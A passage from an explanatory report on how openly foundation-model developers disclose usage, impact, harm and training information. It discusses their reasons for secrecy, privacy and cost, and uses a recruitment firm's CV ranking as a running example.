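"Usage data" includes how much people use the model, where they are and what they use it for. "Impact" covers which products use the model, who its users are and what benefits it brings. Six of the 13 companies scored zero for usage data.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ greatly from what they know. Writer and IBM have the best scores for usage data even though they say they lack information from deployers. Google runs some of the most popular AI products and must know a great deal about how people use them, yet it scored zero. A high score is a good sign of honesty, but it doesn't mean the company could tell the recruitment firm much about other firms that rank CVs.

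Partnership on AI's more recent report is slightly more hopeful. It reviews more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 developers, most of which are also in the Index, according to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026). Between 2025 and 2026, the leading companies made significant progress in sharing usage information, while the others lagged behind. People outside the companies now know more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but they still don't know how often harms and serious incidents occur.

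Gaps in harm reporting are a problem for anyone writing a risk catalogue. Usage figures can show that thousands of people rank CVs with a model, but only reports of harm can show whether the rankings were unfair. Companies report AI-generated sexual images of children, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. They tend to collect feedback more readily on security flaws than on broader safety problems.

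### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies have reasons for not sharing more. A description of the training data and methods could help a competitor copy the model or help someone suing over copyright. Wan and colleagues also point out that publishing a model's risks may make lawsuits from injured customers more likely.

A model's developer can give downstream developers a lot of useful information without revealing how the model was built. If the developer tells a recruitment firm that the model scores Polish CVs 0.3 points too low, a competitor learns very little about how to build a model. The developer could share more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement. IBM earned every point for disclosures about its data, computing power and other resources, so a company can evidently publish these and keep selling models. But IBM's business customers may value openness more than users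 of a free chatbot do, so its example doesn't prove that every company could do the same.

Some fears about disclosure also look exaggerated. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough about how they protect their weights to earn the point for it, even though companies worry that such descriptions would help thieves. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

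The privacy objection is stronger for information that goes from users to developers. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and may not want any company to analyse this, even by machine. A hospital may have promised its patients that nobody outside the hospital will use their notes. Grouping conversations reduces the danger, but the developer still has to process the original text, and users have to trust it to do what it promised. That trust can be hard to earn. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of several large companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, don't explain whether a deletion request also removes a person's data from the training data.

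Developers could instead simply ask business customers how they use a model. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* suggests sharing data on use by country, sector and purpose, along with information about the products people build. A shop, for example, could report "retail, customer service, can issue refunds" once a year without revealing any conversations. Some customers would leave out embarrassing uses and a few would lie, but the developer would still know far more than it does now about why its model matters to them.

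The easiest objection to sympathise with is that reporting takes too much work. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report, and the recruitment firm probably has even less time for 488 questions. Partnership on AI adds that companies lack agreed templates, so each one has to work out what to collect and share.

However, the downstream half of the EU form is short. The rows with a recommended length add up to about 1,100 words, which a developer writes once for all its customers. Sharing test results could also save money overall. If a bias test costs €20,000 and 500 recruitment firms need the result (invented figures), running it separately would cost them €10 million in total. The developer could run it once for €40 per firm, and each firm would then need to pay only for testing its own changes.

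AI can also help collect this information. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for public information about six companies that hadn't submitted reports. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators the agent found information that the human team had missed, and for eight it missed information that the team had found. People still had to check its findings, because some looked relevant but weren't. An agent could collect model cards, policies and known incidents for the recruitment firm in an afternoon, leaving the firm more time to test its own system on real CVs.
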